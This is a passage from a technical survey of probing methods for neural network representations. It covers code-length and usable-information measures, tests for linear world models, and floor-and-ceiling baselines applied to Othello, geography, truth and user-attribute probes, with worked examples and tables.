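| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 420 bits | 535 bits |

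The code for layer B is 115 bits longer because the pattern took longer to learn there. A researcher who tests only the last probe sees no difference between the layers.

Voita and Titov found a real case in ELMo. They used the part-of-speech tags and random tags of Hewitt and Liang, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Code lengths are in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Code length, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, random tags |
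|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 173 | 96.3% | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 91.9% | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 89.4% | 717 |

On the real tags, layers 1 and 2 have nearly the same accuracy, and layer 2 was more accurate with a different random seed. The code for layer 2 is 20% longer than the code for layer 1, and the ranking by code length was the same for all five seeds tested. At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed almost twice as many bits to encode them.

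In a second method, the variational code, Alice sends the probe itself, and the code gets longer as the probe's weights need more precision. Training with this added length as part of the loss removes units that add more to the code than they save. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The code lengths for the real tags were 85 kilobits at layer 1 and 103 at layer 2, which gives the same ranking as the online code.

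Code length is the steadier measure, but it ranks these two layers in the opposite order from selectivity, even though both measures are supposed to capture how easily a probe can read part of speech. Subtracting the accuracies in the table gives a selectivity of 5.6 at layer 1 and 7.9 at layer 2, the same order that Hewitt and Liang found, whereas the code is shorter at layer 1. The difference probably comes from word identity, which lowers a layer's selectivity but shortens the online code if it helps the probe learn faster.

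This also makes the online code vulnerable to a problem that Kunz and Kuhlmann found. With up to 1,024 training examples, a probe for the type of grammatical relation did better on BERT's lowest layer than on layer 6, and layer 6 did better only with more data. They had expected a layer that encodes grammatical relations well to have its largest advantage when the probe has few examples. They guess that the early gains come from simple cues, such as recognising "the", which are easiest to pick up where each vector stands for one word. On ELMo, they improved the word embeddings' early results by writing each vector out twice to match the length of the higher layer's vectors, which adds no information.

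The first thousand labels hardly affect the total code length in Voita and Titov's dataset, which has 950,028 labels, but they could decide the ranking in a dataset of a few thousand. Code lengths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same data, and preferably from activations of the same size.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) gives a Bayesian version of the same trade-off. It scores a set of activations and a type of probe together by the model evidence, which is the probability of the correct labels averaged over all the weights the probe might have had before training. A very flexible probe spreads its probability over many possible labellings, so the correct one gets little. The investigator computes the evidence for linear and multilayer probes and keeps the highest value for each set of activations. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never scored higher than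 trained ones.

### Usable information

Voita and Titov charge a probe for its complexity. Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020) instead fix the family of permitted probes in advance and ask how much any member of that family could extract. If $\mathcal V$ is the family, then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that a probe in $\mathcal V$ can reach when predicting $T$ given the activation $R$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest without $R$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible probe, the difference $H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$ is ordinary mutual information.

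The exclusive-or of two bits shows how much depends on the family. Suppose an activation consists of two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

A logistic probe computes $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. Whatever its weights are,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),$$

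since both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$. The left side contains the two "no" cases and the right side the two "yes" cases. Call $m$ the probe's score in favour of the correct label, which is $s$ for a "yes" and $-s$ for a "no". The four values of $m$ then add up to zero. The penalty for each case is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, a curve that bends upwards, so the average penalty is at least the penalty at the average $m$, which is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The probe reaches this minimum by setting all its weights to zero and ignoring the activation. Its usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

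A probe with two hidden units can compute $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Then $h_1 - 2h_2$ is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 otherwise. With the score $s = 20(h_1 - 2h_2) - 10$, the average penalty is below 0.0001 bits. Larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for this family is 1 bit.

The choice of score matters here too. A linear rule that answers "yes" whenever at least one bit is 1 gets three of the four cases right, so a researcher could report 75% accuracy even though the bits carry no usable information about the label for that probe family.

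Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Suppose layer 4 holds $a$ and $b$, and layer 5 computes their exclusive-or and stores it in a separate coordinate. A logistic probe's usable information about the exclusive-or then rises from 0 to 1 bit, reflecting the computation in layer 5. Conditional probing, which measures what an activation adds to a simpler input, builds on the same definition.

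But the investigator still has to pick the probe family. Suppose the network stores $a$ and the exclusive-or instead of $a$ and $b$. The information is the same, but a logistic probe can now recover the exclusive-or and nothing about $b$. Whether $b$ or the exclusive-or counts as represented depends on which readers the network itself has available.

### Whether easy means linear

Many researchers take "easy to read" to mean "readable by a linear probe", and the architecture of language models gives this view some support. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that transformers pass much of their information through linear steps. Attention moves information between tokens through a linear map, and the last step computes scores for the next token as weighted sums of the final activation's entries. They prove that if such a step can decode a feature, the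 part of the activation that matters for the feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

The theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it cannot show that any particular concept is. In their own experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with a multilayer output step in place of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. They take these results as evidence that linear output steps force a network into linear structure. The experiment also shows that a network can hold and use an answer that a linear probe mostly misses.

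Standard transformers have a linear output step, but they also have a small multilayer network in every layer. That network can compute the exclusive-or of two bits in the activation in one step, just as the probe with two hidden units could. A linear probe is therefore more limited in what it can read out than the network's own parts. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* calls the link between linear probes and ease of extraction spurious, and gives an illustration in which a neural probe has higher model evidence than a linear one.

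So a linear probe's failure does not show that the network lacks the concept. Its success might still seem to show that the concept is one of the directions along which the network organises its inputs.

### A linear readout from random features

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) dispute that inference. They start from a known result about random features, which are numbers that randomly chosen functions compute from the input, as in a neural network with random weights.

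Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be the feature with random settings $\omega$, and let $z(x)$ be the concept, for instance the position of an object in image $x$. Suppose that $z$ is an average of the features, each multiplied by some fixed weight $\beta(\omega)$:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\!\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right].$$

Concepts that vary smoothly with the input generally fit this description if the features are varied enough. Now draw $d$ features at random and give feature $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$. The result is a linear probe with the output

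$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x).$$

This is a sample average whose expected value is $z(x)$. Its expected squared error is at most $K^2B^2/d$, where $K$ is the largest size a feature can have and $B^2$ is the average of $\beta^2$. Doubling the number of features, $d$, halves the bound. With enough features, an accurate linear readout exists even though the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers made handwritten digits easier to classify, which may be a small instance of this.

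The argument does not establish how many features are enough, and the investigator also needs enough labelled cases to find the weights. But it does show that a good linear readout can occur in two very different kinds of network. The concept may account for most of the variation in the activations, or it may be a small part of a large, curved structure that mostly concerns other things. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first case a linear world model, meaning that the activation equals a linear function of the chosen concepts plus a small remainder. They propose three tests to distinguish it from the second.

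Reverse predictivity turns the probe round. An ordinary probe predicts the concepts $z$ from the activation $f(x)$, and its R-squared is the forward R-squared. The reverse probe predicts the activation from the concepts:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2},$$

with the matrix $W$ and the constant $\mu$ chosen for the best fit. This is the share of the activation's variance that is linear in the concepts. If two of 100 numbers in an activation are the concepts themselves and the other 98 are unrelated numbers of the same variance, the forward R-squared is 1 and the reverse R-squared is 0.02.

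Two concepts can account for at most two directions' worth of variance, so Kutluozen and colleagues also compute a ceiling. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most. For $r$ independent concept values, the reverse R-squared cannot exceed

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

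Spectral concentration checks whether the leading directions are the ones that belong to the concepts:

$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} R^2_j,$$

where $R^2_j$ is the share of the variance along the $j$th principal component that is linear in $z$.

The remaining test is generalisation. The investigator fits an ordinary probe under one condition and computes its forward R-squared under another.

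Kutluozen and colleagues tried the tests in a simulation where they knew the answer. The concepts were two numbers drawn from a square. A fixed random function turned them into 256 inputs, and a network with up to 1,024 units per layer processed those. Some networks kept their random weights. Others learned to make the two numbers linearly readable, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At the largest width:

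| Network | Forward R-squared | Reverse R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

A probe cannot distinguish the three networks. Yet even the two trained ones, which have identical forward scores, differ in how much of their variation is linearly unrelated to the concepts. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which pushes the concepts into high-variance directions because reading them from a low-variance direction requires large weights.

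The other two tests did less well when the random network was wide, which is when the random-features argument is strongest. As the network grew from 4 to 1,024 units, its spectral concentration rose from 0.16 to 0.71, and its score on points outside the training region also approached that of the trained networks. Only reverse predictivity kept a large gap between the random and trained networks at every width.

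### Results on trained vision models

For real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew simple scenes of four people and two animals, in two visual styles, and used the twelve position coordinates as the concepts. These are the averages over both styles for DINOv3-B/16, an image model that learned without labels, and for the same architecture with random weights:

| Measure | Trained | Random weights |
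|---|---|---|
| Forward R-squared | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R-squared | 0.188 | 0.023 |
| Reverse R-squared as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when the probe moves to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

At 768 numbers per activation, random features were not yet enough to match the trained model, so even the forward score is evidence here that training did something. The reverse score separates the two networks far more clearly, by a factor of eight. But the trained model is still far from a linear world model of these positions, since its reverse R-squared is only 0.19, compared with a forward R-squared of 0.91.

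The forward and reverse scores can also move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the forward R-squared rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R-squared fell from 0.257 to 0.169. In the larger model, the positions were easier to read out but accounted for a smaller share of the variance. That makes sense for a general-purpose model, which has many other things to represent. Kutluozen and colleagues say that one should probably not expect such models to be linear world models of any short list of concepts. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the trained models reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling, while random models reached 7% to 11%.

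On pictures of a single object against a plain background, a random network could have a higher reverse R-squared than a trained one. On the 3D Shapes dataset, DINOv3 and its random counterpart both had a forward R-squared of 0.96, but the reverse R-squared was 0.11 for DINOv3, 0.67 for the random network and 0.84 for the raw pixels. The object's size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels in such pictures, so a network that merely stays close to its input scores well.

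For this reason Kutluozen and colleagues present their tests as necessary conditions for a linear world model of the chosen concepts. Low scores rule out such a model, but high scores do not establish one. Low scores also do not rule out other orderly encodings, because a network that encodes a concept faithfully along a curve will score low.

Suppose, for example, that a network places all hues evenly around a perfect circle, and the investigator records hue as a number from 0 to 1. The number jumps from 1 back to 0 at red, where the circle has no break. The forward R-squared is then 0.61 and the reverse R-squared is 0.30, although the network's encoding has no flaw. If she records each hue as a sine and a cosine instead, both scores become 1. Similarly, linear probes for board positions in the game Othello failed or succeeded depending on how the researchers labelled the pieces. In two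 of the six comparisons that Kutluozen and colleagues ran on simple-object datasets, the way they wrote down the concepts determined whether the trained or the random network had the higher reverse R-squared.

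## The view that a score needs a floor and a ceiling

A linear probe can score as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, as happened with DINOv3 on simple pictures. Some researchers conclude that a probe score means nothing until it is compared with a floor, which is the score that something much simpler gets on the same data, and a ceiling, which is the best score that anything could get. Early work provided only the floor.

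### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman used an untrained network as the simple comparison in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). They studied LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the usual networks for language tasks before transformers. They trained some on tasks such as translation and language modelling, and left others with their initial random weights. On each network they trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

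These are the percentage accuracies at each network's best layer, next to the accuracy of a rule that gives every word its most common tag in the training data. The language model was trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task | Share of probe training data used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
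| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy leaves the part of the score that comes from training. When the probe is trained on all the data, this part is 3.1 points for parts of speech and 7.7 for supertags. On supertags, the language model beats always guessing the most frequent tag by 21.5 points, and the untrained network beats it by 13.8. With 1% of the data, the part that comes from training grows to 15.3 points for parts of speech and 21.9 for supertags, so the baseline depends heavily on how many labels the probe gets.

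Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising neighbouring words in the activation and memorising which tags went with which combinations of words. Such memorising takes many examples. They tested this by training probes to identify nearby words from one activation, and the probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones. So the language model's lead on tags can't come from better access to the identities of neighbouring words, the explanation that Kunz and Kuhlmann later wanted researchers to rule out.

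The same result shows a weakness of the subtraction. Training made the networks discard some information about individual words that helps a probe guess tags. The difference in accuracy reflects both the information training added and the information it removed, so it may understate what the language model learned about syntax.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a remedy for this problem. The usual comparison trains one probe on the activation $R$ and another on a baseline $B$, such as the network's word embeddings, and subtracts:

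$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B).$$

Suppose that every word has a usual tag, which is correct 90% of the time, and one rare alternative, and that a layer stores only a single bit, which records whether the word has its rare tag in this sentence. A probe on that layer alone does badly because the layer doesn't identify the word. Subtracting the word-embedding baseline from the probe's accuracy then gives a score far below zero, even though the layer holds exactly the information that the word embeddings lack.

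Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

The square brackets mean that the investigator joins two vectors end to end, and $\mathbf 0$ is a vector of zeros that fills the place of the activation. In the example, a probe that can combine the word with the extra bit gets every tag right, so the layer earns 10 points. If performance is cross-entropy with its sign reversed, the difference estimates the conditional version of usable information:

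$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R).$$

Pimentel and colleagues define their gain over a control function as a conditional quantity. Hewitt and colleagues point out that in practice it amounts to the plain subtraction, because both methods train their two probes separately.

Conditional probing helps compare ELMo's layers 1 and 2, which selectivity and code length rank in opposite orders. By plain subtraction, layer 1 has 0.20 bits of information about fine-grained parts of speech that a linear probe can use, and layer 2 has 0.16. When the probe also receives the word embeddings, the figures are 0.21 and 0.20. Layer 1 stays ahead, as it does by code length, but most of its lead under plain subtraction came from information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings, plain subtraction suggested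 that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part already available in the embeddings fades, while the rest lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave similar results.

A conditional gain of 0.2 bits still has no scale, because it could be nearly all the information that the sentence adds beyond the word itself, or a small part of it.

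### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg, an independent researcher, added the upper limit in a single-author preprint in October 2026. No published replies or replications seem to have appeared yet.

Let $T$ be the target, $O$ a set of simple inputs that the investigator declares, and $I$ the whole input, which includes $O$. The floor and the ceiling are the highest R-squared that any predictor could reach from each:

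$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

The numerators are the average squared errors that remain when the predictor is perfect. The headroom is $\Delta = \rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$, and the normalised score is the share of it that a probe recovers:

$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2},$$

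where $R_H^2$ is the probe's R-squared on new data. The ceiling restates the data-processing inequality in terms of R-squared, so no probe on the activation can exceed it. The floor doesn't limit the probe in the same way. A probe can score below it, but a score at or below the floor is no evidence that the activation holds anything beyond the simple inputs.

Suppose a network reads restaurant bills, each with the customer's comment on the service, and the target is the total the customer paid, including the tip. The simple input is the price of the meal. The bill doesn't show the tip, so the network has to infer it from the comment. Suppose also that prices have a variance of 400 and tips vary independently with a variance of 100. The price alone then explains 400 of the total variance of 500, so the floor is 0.8. If half of the variance in tips can be predicted from the comments, the ceiling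 is 0.9 and the headroom is 0.1. A probe with an R-squared of 0.8 may be reading off only the price, although most researchers would be pleased with that score. A probe with an R-squared of 0.85 recovers half of the headroom.

Headroom can vanish in two ways. The first is weak target sensitivity, in which the target barely depends on the hidden variable. If all customers leave nearly the same tip, with a variance of 1, the floor rises to 400/401, or 0.9975. Even comments that revealed every tip exactly could add only 0.0025, and a probe could score 0.99 on a network that ignores the comments. The second is weak identification, in which the input barely reveals the hidden variable. If tips still have a variance of 100 but every customer writes "thank you", the ceiling falls to the floor of 0.8 because no network could infer the tips.

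Garg proves a bound for each case. Write the target as $T = f(O, Z)$, with $Z$ the hidden variable and $X$ the evidence about it. Then

$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X;Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $L(O)$ is the steepest rate at which the target changes with $Z$, $M$ is the most that $Z$ can change the target, and $I(X;Z \mid O)$ is the mutual information, in nats, between the evidence and the hidden variable given the simple inputs. For the nearly constant tips, $L$ is 1 and the first bound is 1/401, which is exactly the most a score can rise above the floor.

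### Similar scores on different data

Garg's clearest example of misleading raw scores comes from scGPT, a model trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The count of a gene in a cell varies partly because the machine reads some cells more thoroughly than others (the sequencing depth) and partly because cells really differ. The target is how precisely the data determine the gene's average activity:

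$$T_g = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{1/d_i + b}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the sequencing depth of cell $i$ and $b$ is the biological variation of the gene. The simple inputs are the depths, and inferring $b$ also requires the counts. Garg estimated $b$ from one half of the cells and took everything else from the other half, so that computing the ceiling would not just recompute the target.

The last row of this table comes from a different test. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a model for tabular data, to predict the difference between two electron energies in molecules, then probed it for one of those energies. The floor uses general properties of the molecule, and the whole input adds its detailed geometry.

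| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, one donor | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Blood cells, several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| Breast tumour cells | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |
| Lung tumour cells | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |
| Molecules, electron energy | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 69% |

The calculation for the first row is $(0.81 - 0.60)/(0.97 - 0.60) = 0.57$, and for the second it is $(0.57 - 0.13)/(0.97 - 0.13) = 0.52$. Most of the difference between the raw scores comes from sequencing depth, which predicts the target well in the first dataset and poorly in the second. A researcher with only the raw scores would conclude that scGPT handles the first dataset far better. The raw score for the molecules is almost the same as for the second dataset, but the molecule probe covers more of the range between its floor and ceiling.

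A second experiment used simulated data, for which Garg could compute the floor and ceiling exactly. Garg trained small transformers, the largest with 794,000 parameters, to perform a meta-analysis, pooling the results of 32 studies to estimate the overall effect. The network received each study's result and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, but not $\tau^2$, the variance of the true effects between studies. The correct weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and the probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple inputs were the sampling variances.

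Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise, which had made up 31% of a study's variance at the median, made up 71%. For the largest network:

| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the ceiling also fell, because noisier studies carry less information about $\tau^2$. The share of headroom rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which is within the variation between training runs. Estimated with linear probes throughout, the headroom dropped from 0.62 to 0.33 and the conditional gain from 0.58 to 0.31. Without the headroom for comparison, the drop in conditional gain would have misleadingly suggested that the layer was badly damaged.

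The network's own error did rise, from 3% above that of an ideal estimator to about twice that estimator's error. Some of the increase was unavoidable, because the ideal estimator was given $\tau^2$ and the network was not. Garg didn't compute the lowest error possible without $\tau^2$, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the later steps of the network also used the activations less well.

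### Place names and dates

Garg applied the same method to four well-known studies of language models. Garg based the floors on simple features of the text, such as counts of short letter sequences, and on the best of several linear and non-linear models trained on the same examples as the probe. With one exception, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) claimed that language models learn linear representations of space and time at several scales. They fed the names of places, people, artworks and headlines to the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes, with a penalty on large weights, to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations. They took the results as evidence against the view that such models learn only "an enormous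 collection of superficial statistics". They added that these representations are basic ingredients of a dynamic causal world model but don't amount to one in themselves.

Garg's floor uses only the spelling of the name, by counting two- to four-character sequences. The two figures in the last columns are for the models with 7 and 70 billion weights.

| Target | Spelling floor | Published probes | Share of headroom |
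|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Artworks and entertainment, release date | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines, publication date | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

Spelling predicts location partly because names often contain a state, a borough or a street number. The probes still do far better than spelling at world and national scale. In New York, the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling, and the larger model's is within the spelling floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but according to Garg, their own check with whole boroughs held out had already given results only slightly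 better than chance.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) used a more demanding comparison for the same data. It tested static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector learned from large amounts of text. These embeddings also predict coordinates and years of death. Language models still did better on several tasks, but mostly because they were better at putting a place in the right country or a person in the right century. They were little better at the finer ordering that a map or timeline would need. Static vectors for Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between people or places with the same name, matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and Pythia-2.8B on coordinates.

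*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why word embeddings do so well. How often two place names occur together depends mostly on the distance between the places. The paper proves that word embeddings trained on such text arrange places as a curved sheet, and finds similar shapes in large language models.

Whether this refutes Gurnee and Tegmark depends on how we read their claim. If they mean that the network holds information about geography that its input does not spell out, the spelling floor is the right comparison and the claim holds, except in New York. If they mean that the network has learned more than which words occur together, the word embeddings are the right comparison and little of the claim holds, though the network could still have learned a map from those word statistics.

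### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the moves of Othello games and claimed that it had developed a model of the board. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to her own colour, so the state of the board depends on flips that the list of moves does not contain. Non-linear probes recovered the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.98, and linear probes with 0.76 to 0.79. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then showed that linear probes do much better if each square is labelled mine, theirs or empty, relative to the player about to move.

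The moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 1. Garg computed three floors, each using all the inputs of the previous one plus others, and trained new probes. On the absolute labels, the linear probe reached 0.74 and the non-linear probe reached 0.89. On the relative labels, the linear probe reached 0.99. The last three columns give the share of headroom each probe recovered.

| Simple inputs | Floor | Linear, absolute | Non-linear, absolute | Linear, relative |
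|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed a disc on each square, ignoring flips | 0.80–0.81 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

A baseline that records where each player placed discs but ignores flips would be more accurate than the linear probe on the absolute labels. Even the published linear accuracies fall just short of this floor. On the relative labels, the linear probe recovers nearly all of the accuracy that accounting for flips would add to the baseline.

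The linear probe's negative result on absolute colour labels therefore reflects the choice of labels. A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has. Combining these two facts requires an exclusive-or, which a linear probe can't compute. Adding a floor doesn't stop the score from depending on how the investigator labels the concept.

### Truth and user attributes

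In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) claimed that a single direction in a language model's activations separates true statements from false ones, and that a probe fitted to one set of statements also works on others. As a floor, Garg used a classifier on the words, word pairs and short letter sequences of each statement. It scored close to the chance level of 0.5 on most of the datasets, but reached 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of comparisons between numbers, where the wording is almost enough to predict the answer. If the numbers go up to about a hundred, a claim that something is "larger than ninety" will usually be false.

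Transfer between datasets is a better test, because a cue from number words is no help with Spanish vocabulary. These are accuracies on the second dataset, for the floor and for the published difference-of-means probes on Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights:

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
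| City locations, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| City locations | Negated city locations | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The probes recover 92% to 98% of the headroom in the first two rows. Garg concludes that truth transferred across datasets is a claim that wording can't explain, which is fair for those rows. In the last two, the floors fall far below chance because the cues reverse: wording that marks a true statement in one dataset marks a false one in the other. Garg doesn't compute a share of headroom for such cases. But the raw accuracies matter, since three of the four are near chance or well below it. The direction found by the probe transferred well when its training data contained statements of both kinds, and mostly failed to transfer to the opposite kind when it had seen only one. (Later tests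 of truth probes raise further problems.)

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that a chatbot builds an internal model of its user. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict four user attributes from conversations in which language models played users of a given kind. They applied their reading probes after a prompt asking the model about the user, and applied their control probes, which they used to steer the chatbot, at the end of the user's message.

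| Attribute | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The floor here, a classifier that counts words, does as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. Some of the cues it uses aren't about the user. When Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the text. Chen and colleagues' accuracies are therefore no evidence for a model of the user. Garg says they don't count against one either, because the role-played users were meant to reveal their attributes, which left a probe almost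 no room to beat the floor.

### What the reference points depend on

The method is only as good as the floor and the ceiling, and each depends on choices that the investigator makes.

In the Othello table, the linear probe on absolute labels recovers a third of the headroom or falls well below the floor, depending on which simple inputs the floor includes. Garg accepts that different floors answer different questions and recommends two safeguards. Investigators should state the target, the simple inputs and the whole input before they look at any probe scores. Where no single floor is obviously right, they should also report a nested series of floors, as Garg did for Othello. The series shows readers how much the verdict depends on the floor, but it can make a result look more robust than it is if the added inputs barely change the floor. When Garg added three groups of properties to the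 floor for the molecules, one after another, the share of headroom only fell from 71% to 69%, but the floor itself only rose from 0.38 to 0.39. As for the first safeguard, Garg chose floors for the four language-model studies after their scores were public.

The floor also means different things in different parts of the paper. In the meta-analysis, the simple inputs leave out the studies' results, so they contain less information than the whole input. In the language-model studies, the simple inputs come from the same text that the network receives. The letter sequences in a place name nearly always identify the name, so a perfect predictor would do as well from them as from the name, and by the definition of the floor there would be no headroom. Garg acknowledges this and, in these cases, takes the floor to be the best score that a fixed set of models can reach when trained on the probe's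 training data. This floor measures how easily the answer can be learned, much as usable information does, and using a model with more prior knowledge raises it, as word embeddings did for geography.

A high share of headroom therefore shows different things in the two cases. If a layer merely copied its input, a probe on it would score about the same as the floor for place names, so the published scores are evidence that the network added something. In the meta-analysis, a probe on such a layer could reach the ceiling, because Garg's probes include non-linear models that can compute $\tau^2$ themselves. A share of 78% shows that the layer kept most of the relevant evidence. To find out whether the network did the inference, the investigator would need a weaker probe, or an untrained network for comparison, as in Zhang and Bowman's experiment.

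Errors in the floor or ceiling can change the result substantially. For world places, the larger model's probe scored 0.91 over a floor of 0.61, which is 77% of the headroom if the ceiling is 1. If the true ceiling were 0.95, the share would be 88%. If a better name-based baseline raised the floor to 0.75, the share would be 64%. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive share, while underestimating the floor raises it. Garg therefore treats these figures as approximate.

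Underestimating the ceiling also inflates the result. In the meta-analysis, a linear probe scored 0.60 and the exact ceiling was 0.82, so the probe recovered 73% of the headroom. If the ceiling were instead estimated with a linear model on features of the input, which reached only 0.63, the probe would appear to recover 95%.

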